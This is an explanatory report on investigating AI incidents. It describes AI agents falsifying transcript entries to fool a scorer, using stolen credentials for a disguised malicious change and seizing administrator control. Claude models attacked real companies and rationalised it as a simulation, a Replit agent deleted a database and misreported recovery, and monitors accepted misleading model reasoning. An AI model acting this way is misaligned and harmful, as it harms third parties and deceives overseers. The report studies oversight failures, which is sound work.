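Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices during three visits between July 29 and August 16, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

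The investigators handed most of the reading to "analysis agents" that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each of twelve searches, Sol went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

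Sol, the reviewer, was also one of the models under investigation, all of which came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues estimate that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an unreleased research model for nearly all the rest. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol, with training meant to make it persistent and good at working with other agents.

### Errors that took time to notice

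Wijk and colleagues were slow to catch some of the analysis agents' errors, so they expect that their report contains others they have not caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, incomplete or very hard to understand.

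Some of the figures also depended heavily on how the investigators worded a search. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring, put the figure at around 50%. The investigators think 20% is probably too low, but they give no sensitivity or false alarm rate for the search, so readers cannot correct the estimate.

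In the most serious miss, an early search for deception did not detect that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), the investigators discovered this on their second-to-last day, while following up on that search, and then added a search specifically for tampering.

### "Approval from the board"

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent that proposed the change had gotten "approval from the board".

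The "board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying, but they found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that this made their account too favorable about the agents' reasoning and deception. It may also have made the attack look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, since the agents described their own work in those terms.

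It is unclear whether Sol did this because the agents were closely related models. Sol read the transcripts as documents to assess, a setting in which self-attribution bias is not at its strongest. Any model might repeat an account it reads in a transcript, much as reviewers in the cybersecurity experiment overrated a poor plan labelled "optimal defender". The investigators could have tested this by giving the same transcripts to another developer's model. If that model had made the same excuse, Sol's relationship to the agents would be a less likely explanation.

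The case shows why a second opinion from the same model can be a poor safeguard. The second analysis agent was supposed to check a misleading account but gave a more misleading one. We can't tell from one case how often this happened. The investigators got somewhat better results when they changed their instructions to the agents, but they still think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

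### No protection against a dishonest analyst

The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident they would have caught it. They had some reason to worry, because agents running on the same model had cooperated in activity the agents knew was unwanted.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said it would have been very hard to tell if Sol had tried to hide the most concerning material. She called their method "completely not robust to that", although she does not think it happened. Sol reported much that reflected badly on the agents, including falsified records and agents that knew the attack was out of bounds. This makes it unlikely that Sol hid everything damaging, but it could still have left out a few of the worst cases.

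### How they found that most of the data was missing

The investigators' most useful check tested whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and had an analysis agent look for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts covered nearly everything, the analysis agent should have found nearly all the writers.

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the activity.

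| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet measured |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

Before the second visit, the investigators proposed a much broader set of transcripts, but said they could also publish with the existing set if they described its limits. OpenAI chose the existing set because gathering the rest would take substantial extra time. After the tracing test, OpenAI collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and invited the investigators back.

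They repeated the test on the new set. The analysis agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent whose transcript they had. It could not trace the remaining one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the message board activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, since 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 95%. The share of activity they could read was lower because many transcripts had gaps.

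Having an analysis agent check the evidence given to other analysis agents is less circular than it may seem, because a person can confirm a match by opening the transcript. If the agent misses a match, the data looks less complete than it is, which would lead the investigators to ask for more data. That error is much safer than false reassurance. The test doesn't cover messages the agents sent elsewhere, although the investigators believe these were a small minority.

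According to Greenblatt, the investigators learned about the falsified entries and the broad structure of the agents' projects only on their third visit, when they had fuller data. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that until then they did not know whether the agents' orders and vetoes served a purpose or were a strange kind of play-acting. A report based on the second visit alone could have described the data accurately and still missed much of what happened.

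### Checking times and reading by hand

The transcripts included only approximate start and end times. With help from analysis agents, the investigators estimated the times of individual actions from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments.

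In a larger test, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but this overstates the method's accuracy because known times tended to occur close together. Where they were sparse, the estimates could be hours off, with a maximum error of about nine hours. The order of events over several days is therefore much more reliable than the order of two actions a few minutes apart.

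The investigators also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. The analysis agents had picked most of these passages, OpenAI researchers had suggested some, and others were random. Reading a passage an agent picked is a good way to check what the agent said about it, but it reveals little about the passages the agent passed over. This is a serious gap when the concern is that the agent might be too lenient.

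### Falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. The agents falsified these entries to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, but the investigators used records that contained the falsified entries.

The falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot once someone looked. The agents had not altered their visible reasoning, where some openly discussed what they were doing. The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search missed at least one case the investigators knew about from other evidence.

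More ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. The argument is reasonable but depends partly on searches by the same analysis agents. Records that the agents could not alter would be stronger evidence. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on July 13, and the transcripts are consistent with this.

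### Could people have done it without AI?

Wijk and colleagues judged that the work was infeasible without AI in the time they had, and this is hard to dispute. Semafor estimated that each transcript was nearly eight novels long. At that length, three people each reading a novel a day could have finished about two transcripts in six days.

Critics accept that the investigators needed help but doubt that AI help is good enough. Albergotti writes that using AI to counter dangerous AI got a real-world test and "came up short". Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, argues that a model asked to read documents answers the questions it is given, while a person who reads them also comes up with new ones. The first search for deception missed the falsified entries, which partly supports Sloan. But the investigators later found them while following up on AI output, so having AI read the documents can still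 lead to new questions if people have time to follow up.

Lack of time was a large part of the problem. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a six-day limit, which they had already extended twice. With several months and more staff, people could have read a random sample of transcripts in full to measure how much the analysis agents missed.

The analysis agents' weaknesses also fit METR's May 2026 assessment of the AI agents that leading developers used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries. Deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone is closer to these tasks, while tracing a message to its writer is closer to the software projects. METR's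 findings were about general abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about how well agents investigate.

Hugging Face had an easier job investigating the attack from its side. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that usually takes days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from another developer, on its own computers.

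This reviewer turned out to be unrelated to the attackers, although Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents had attacked it. The reviewer also worked from Hugging Face's records and had the narrower task of establishing what the attackers had done and which credentials they had reached. Hugging Face gives no error rates, so we cannot tell whether this analysis was more accurate. The company's experience does suggest that an organisation should choose and test an outside reviewer before it needs one.

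Greenblatt expects such investigations to get harder. He thinks AI agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability, even with AI's help, to understand what the agents are doing.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI had a lot of control over the investigation. It set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. One of these, about the test's contribution, was added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had restricted access to that model after the incident, including for its own researchers.

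OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The quoted passages matter because OpenAI's own account contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out.

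The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge another pressure, that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for twice inviting the investigators back and for giving them data that made the report much more revealing.

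The limits on scope are harder to make up for than the redactions, because the investigators could not note what they had never examined. According to OpenAI, its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert found agents using an improvised message board during an earlier run of the same test, and advised that the run did not need to stop. The investigators had no mandate to assess that decision. On July 19, after the period they studied, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Platformer notes that what happened next remains unknown, because it was outside METR's scope and OpenAI has said little about it.

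## Can an AI's own explanation of an incident be relied on?

An AI's explanation of its own conduct can give investigators a useful lead, but they should not rely on it without other evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic largely accepted its Claude models' written explanations of why they had attacked real companies during tests, but it withdrew its confidence in those explanations about six weeks later.

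### Three attacks during cybersecurity tests

The attacks happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face.

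Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its simulated target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system nearby after its target machine shut down. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

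All three models wrote down their reasons as they worked. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. It gave the 2026 date on the computers' clocks as one sign of this. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

The July report took most of this at face value. It described the models as acting on a false belief and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was also blaming two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published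 on September 9, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

What needs fixing depends on why the models attacked. If they attacked only because the instructions misinformed them, sealed test environments and accurate instructions would solve most of the problem. If they would have attacked anyway, Anthropic also has to change how it trains them.

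### Rerunning the incident with different evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the model from points in the transcript and editing the results it had just received.

At one of these points, the model was about to commit to the malicious package. With added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without them. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun, it noted that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and wrote "proceeding regardless".

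The model's view of its surroundings still affected its actions. When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route in reruns, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Mythos 5 may therefore have treated a real target as possible but unlikely until the evidence was unambiguous. That would still be reckless, but different from knowing that the target was real and lying about it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

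The three models gave different explanations, and different evidence stopped them.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What reliably stopped the attack in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | An outright statement that the host was on the real internet |
| Research model | It was simulated, until the model recognised a real company | A statement that the target was real, placed in the model's own reasoning |
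| Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

Opus 4.7's explanation held up best. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the site (67% of reruns, compared with 69% before). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. These results are what one would expect if the model was treating the attack as authorised. However, it had never checked whether the attack was authorised, and it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

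When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. Having already started on a course of action seems to have kept it going, an influence that researchers would not have found by reading the models' reasons.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, when Anthropic cited it as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. When researchers restarted the model at that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half the runs would continue for more than 120 further actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, some runs might never stop.

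These percentages apply to specific moments in specific transcripts. Each rerun started with everything the model had already done, including harmful steps, which may have made further harm more likely. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the replies from outside computers, which may not have resembled the real ones.

### Showing the evidence without the story

Researchers also gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. The gap was smaller for the research model, with fresh copies judging 66% of its evidence to be real, compared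 with 31% in the original run.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original model had instructions the fresh copies lacked. A person told that there is no internet access would reasonably assume that a realistic web page was part of a realistic exercise, and the July report made roughly this argument. The fresh copies also had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model's comments were unprompted.

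But the instruction cannot justify ignoring evidence indefinitely. Suppose it made a simulation 99% likely at the start, so the odds of a real internet were 1 to 99. A clue that is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation triples those odds. Five such independent clues multiply them by 243, to 243 to 99, or a 71% chance that the internet is real. A very good simulation would produce many of the same clues, so each might count for much less. Even so, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions without ever running a systematic test to find out where it was.

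### Asking the model afterwards

A more obvious approach is to ask the model partway through. Researchers cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

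The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of cases. It stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% at most.

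An AI model's confessions are no easier to interpret than its denials, because a model that concedes under pointed questioning might do so whether or not the accusation is true. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. The research model fully or partly admitted to biased reasoning in every answer, but researchers had already described the bias in their question and asked whether it was one.

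### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic's last method examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of relying on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's tools turns these activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word.

The first tool produced some version of "this is real" for 44 (19%) of 234 actions for which Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated. The second found activity linked to words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was describing a simulation (11.6% of positions in the text) than in comparable passages (8.2%). Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down.

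Neither is strong evidence. The first tool can make things up, so its output is partly another AI-written account that needs checking. It described a few of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing". The model may have been rationalising, or the tool may have just been summarising the text, in which the model argued that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic treats these findings as inconclusive by themselves.

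Anthropic says it trusts visible reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is hard to reconcile with its own findings, because both methods depend on the model's account of itself, and the reruns did more than either to discredit that account. However, AI graders classified the rerun results, and staff could not check them all. Among these results, Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between two versions of a transcript, because a grader that is always slightly too harsh would distort them much less than it would a single percentage.

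### A second incident, with another investigator

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes it harder to blame everything on the configuration mistake, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

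In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

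A drawback of any such recreation is that the targets really are simulated, so the model correctly concludes that they are, even if its reasons are bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when Anthropic made its surroundings look more real.

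### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic also had to revise its count of incidents. Its first review relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then broke into a stranger's machine. The model had tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. In this case, its actions supported the view that it would rather have stopped.

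Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

The result is only mildly reassuring. The search found all four known incidents, but its true sensitivity could still be as low as 40%, and Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the search. Claude was also reviewing its own model family and may have shared some of its blind spots. METR's investigation should be a better check, because METR's agreement gives it eight weeks, with the option of more, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

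### When the explanation convinces the monitor

A misleading explanation can also affect an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, and Anthropic is working to make this monitor harder to mislead.

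The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with their analysis agents. But discarding the reasoning altogether would be a mistake. In the research model's incident, the same monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model had not written about the harm it caused. The reviewer should read the reasoning last, as with the insurer's claims.

### Why a chatbot may produce a plausible story

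These problems also occur outside security tests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent said that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results, and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

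Lemkin could check the claim about restoring the data, which was false, but nobody could check the claim about panic in the same way. The claim about panic resembles what a person might write after a similar accident, and language models are trained on many such apologies.

A chatbot writes its answer from the text it is given. If the conversation still contains the agent's actions, the chatbot can consult them, but it has no separate memory of the computation that led to each one. In a new conversation, it may not have even the actions. If the insurer's staff open a new chat and ask why the deployed system refused a claim in March, the chatbot can only read the file and suggest reasons that fit a refusal, as it could for an approval. Those reasons may well be correct, since a sound refusal usually has good reasons in the file, but the chatbot is not remembering them.

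Mythos 5's answers changed in a way that fits this account. During long runs, software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. In the package incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects in almost none of its answers before the second such replacement, and in about 40% of them immediately afterwards. The text it was answering from had changed, but the model had not gone back and investigated.

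Questions about an AI's conduct are therefore most useful when staff can check the answer against other evidence. If they ask which file the AI opened before it refused a claim, they can check its answer in the log, but the log won't show whether it considered the customer's photographs carefully.

### Letting AI write the incident review

Software companies increasingly have AI write the whole account of an incident, usually from chat messages and system alerts. Brent Chapman, a consultant who trains companies to handle incidents, argues against this in Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) because he thinks the document matters less than the work of writing it. For example, an engineer might start to write that a software update caused the outage, trace the sequence, and realise the update only exposed an older fault. Another might write that "the team decided", then remember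 that one person made the decision and the others went along. Colleagues correct one another's memories in the comments. If AI writes the document, nobody makes these discoveries, and readers cannot tell that anything is missing.

Chapman would still use AI to gather messages and screenshots, edit human-written drafts, find similar past incidents, and point out gaps, such as 26 minutes without timeline entries. He sells advice on incident management, so he has a financial interest in reviews that take skill and time.

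Lorin Hochstein makes a related argument in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, 2026). If AI writes faulty code, a test may fail, and if it misdiagnoses an outage, the outage continues. A wrong incident report has no such immediate consequence, so a plausible account with an invented cause can stay on file for years. Hochstein also points out that the AI won't talk to the people involved. At the insurer, a manager might have changed the rule on burst pipes in a phone call. An AI working from the claims system would have no record of the call and might blame the weather data.

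The companies that sell these tools accept more of this than one might expect. Frank (2026), in *Our AI has never gotten an incident timeline wrong*, replies to Chapman on behalf of Rootly, whose product drafts incident reviews. Frank says the timeline is reliable because the AI only sorts recorded events by their timestamps. This keeps the AI from inventing events, but the timeline can still omit events that nobody recorded. Frank gives no test results to support the claim in the title.

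Rootly's product also proposes causes, which Chapman would leave to people. Frank argues that the realistic alternative is often a thin report typed at 11pm, or no report. Frank also says that a draft gives people something to dispute, and that an engineer whose update it wrongly blames will object within seconds. But Frank concedes that a draft also lets an uninterested team approve a report faster, and that Rootly cannot yet measure whether teams learn anything. These admissions are somewhat more credible because they go against the company's interest.

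Frank's defence works best when someone in the room saw what happened, so it is much weaker when an AI did the work under review. If the deployed system refused the sixty burst-pipe claims overnight, no member of staff remembers refusing them, and nobody will immediately recognise a wrong explanation. The deployed system wrote the notes and another AI turns them into a report, so the first person to think about the cause may be the one who signs the report.

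Another seller, incident.io, sets limits similar to Chapman's. *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?* (2026) warns that AI can make incident reviews "faster and quietly useless". It favors using AI to condense records but leaving people to work out why the causes came together, because someone has to own and defend that conclusion. Datadog's *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety* acknowledges that polished drafts may contain false information.

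### Do people correct the draft?

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, a study with 18 security analysts at Google, found that AI summaries of security incidents left out critical details in 35% of cases and added factual errors in 42%. The two groups may overlap, so between 42% and 77% of the summaries had at least one of these faults. Newer models may do better. The harm such faults do depends on whether people correct them.

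When analysts and AI worked together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable and consistent. A readable, consistent summary can still be wrong, though, and none of these three benefits shows how many of the AI's errors the analysts removed.

Experiments in medicine have measured deference more directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced also fell, from 82% to 46%. Rating a scan is a narrower task than judging a written account, so the effect on incident reviews could be quite different.

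People don't always defer to AI, though. While screening its training tasks for flaws, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. Accepting a draft and dismissing a warning both let a busy reviewer finish sooner, which may explain some errors of both kinds.

Before anyone opens the AI's draft, the insurer could ask everyone involved in an incident to write a few lines about what they think happened. Staff can then check the records wherever those notes differ from the draft. For the burst-pipe claims, where nobody saw the decisions, one person could read ten of the sixty files and write down a likely cause before reading the draft. That might take a morning, which is too long to spend on every small error but reasonable when sixty households are waiting for money.

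## Can an AI measure how much its own deployment contributed?

An AI can roughly estimate how much of an organisation's work AI now does. Estimating how much the AI contributed is much harder, because that depends on what people would have achieved without it. Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026, is an ambitious attempt to estimate AI's share of the work. Claude both gathered and rated the evidence, which was about its own work.

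The index is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic wants the public to be able to see how far AI has taken over the work of building the next AI.

### How Claude arrived at 26%

1. Anthropic sampled its staff, and Claude reconstructed each person's week from Slack messages and other internal documents.
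2. This produced about 15,000 tasks, which Anthropic sorted into 542 categories. Some categories contain others, and 378 are at the lowest level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index.
3. One Claude agent gathered evidence about how staff did each kind of task and how much they used AI.
4. A separate Claude agent read that evidence and assigned an automation level.

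The levels come from the research group Epoch AI and run from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached level 5.

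Using one agent to search and another to judge keeps the judge from being biased towards its own earlier search. But both agents are Claude, and the judge sees only what the first agent found. If an engineer settled on an approach in an unrecorded conversation and Claude then wrote the code, the documents may show only the code. Anthropic acknowledges that the judge may repeat the errors of the model it checks.

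The 26% is also sensitive to small rating errors, because so much of the work is just one level below. If the judge rated one in ten collaborative tasks a level too high, the true share led by Claude would be about 19%. February's figure of 1% is some reassurance, since a judge that made this error would probably have found more. But that argument fails if Claude has since begun to leave many more traces in the company's documents, which seems likely.

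### What agreement with staff shows

Anthropic checked the ratings by asking employees to rate work too. Claude chose the same level as the employee 59% of the time, whereas two employees chose the same level only 35% of the time. Claude's rating was within one level of the employee's in 97% of cases.

These figures show that Claude was not rating at random and that it uses the scale roughly as staff do, but they don't show that the ratings are right. If Claude always gave the correct level and each employee did so 59% of the time, Claude would match an employee 59% of the time. Two employees with independent errors would match at least 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), and more often if they sometimes made the same mistake. So the published figures are fairly close to what a perfect judge would produce. But if Claude and the employees all rated one level higher than in this example, the match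 rates would stay the same and all of Claude's ratings would be wrong.

A narrow range of ratings also makes agreement more likely. In the August results, about 26% of the work was at the level where Claude led, roughly 65% was one level below, and the rest was lower. Two raters who assigned levels in those proportions without looking at the tasks would match about 50% of the time. They would be within one level of each other about 95% of the time if the rest all sat at a single level. The tasks in Anthropic's check were probably more varied than that, given how rarely two employees matched. Still, the 97% means little unless we know how widely the ratings were spread.

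The raters may also rely on the same source. An employee trying to remember a week in July will probably look at the same Slack messages that Claude read. If someone wrote "Claude fixed the training run", both may conclude that Claude led the work, even if a person spent the morning working out what was wrong. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to AI judges whose outputs are highly correlated. The same caution makes sense when a person and an AI rely on the same record.

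Employees who work with Claude all day may not be independent raters. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude's coding agent. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The trial was about choices in an analysis, and nobody has tested whether Claude sways people's views of how much it helped them.

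A stronger check compares the AI's label with something that neither rater produced. Anthropic did this in its economic research, where a model read transcripts of coding sessions and labelled the kind of work in each. Software had separately logged whether any lines of code changed, and it recorded changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. Logs can't show who led a task, which depends partly on who had the idea, but they could at least reveal when a judge credits Claude with work that never happened.

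The figures on oversight need an outside check as well. IT之家 reports that a monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. That could mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detected it when they did. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person.

### A share of the work is not a contribution

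Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure how much faster Anthropic is working. If Claude led 26% of the work, measured in hours, and did that part instantly, staff would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller if the finished code then waits a week for computing power.

AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and AI leads 10 of them. The AI then takes on 40 small clean-up jobs that the team had put off for years. AI's share rises from 10% to 36% (50 of 140 tasks), although people do as much as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a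 person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of labour, because people would probably never have made them.

An earlier test from the same work came closer to comparing Claude with people. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

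Anthropic cautions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since it deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong. The comparison also lacks a holdout again: the judge knew what followed from the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, so the judge couldn't see whether it would have failed. The trend is more informative than either figure because it compares every model on the same 129 moments.

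### People misjudge AI's effect too

Asking staff how much AI helps them is simple but unreliable. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date as a measure of the tools. METR began a second trial later in 2025, with better AI. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned from the first trial (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

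METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most were probably missing from the study. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that some developers relied on AI so heavily that they would not work without it, even for a study. An organisation that wants this sort of comparison has to make it early, before people refuse to join the group that works without AI.

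The finding that people misjudge the effect has held up better than the 19% figure. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March of that year. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

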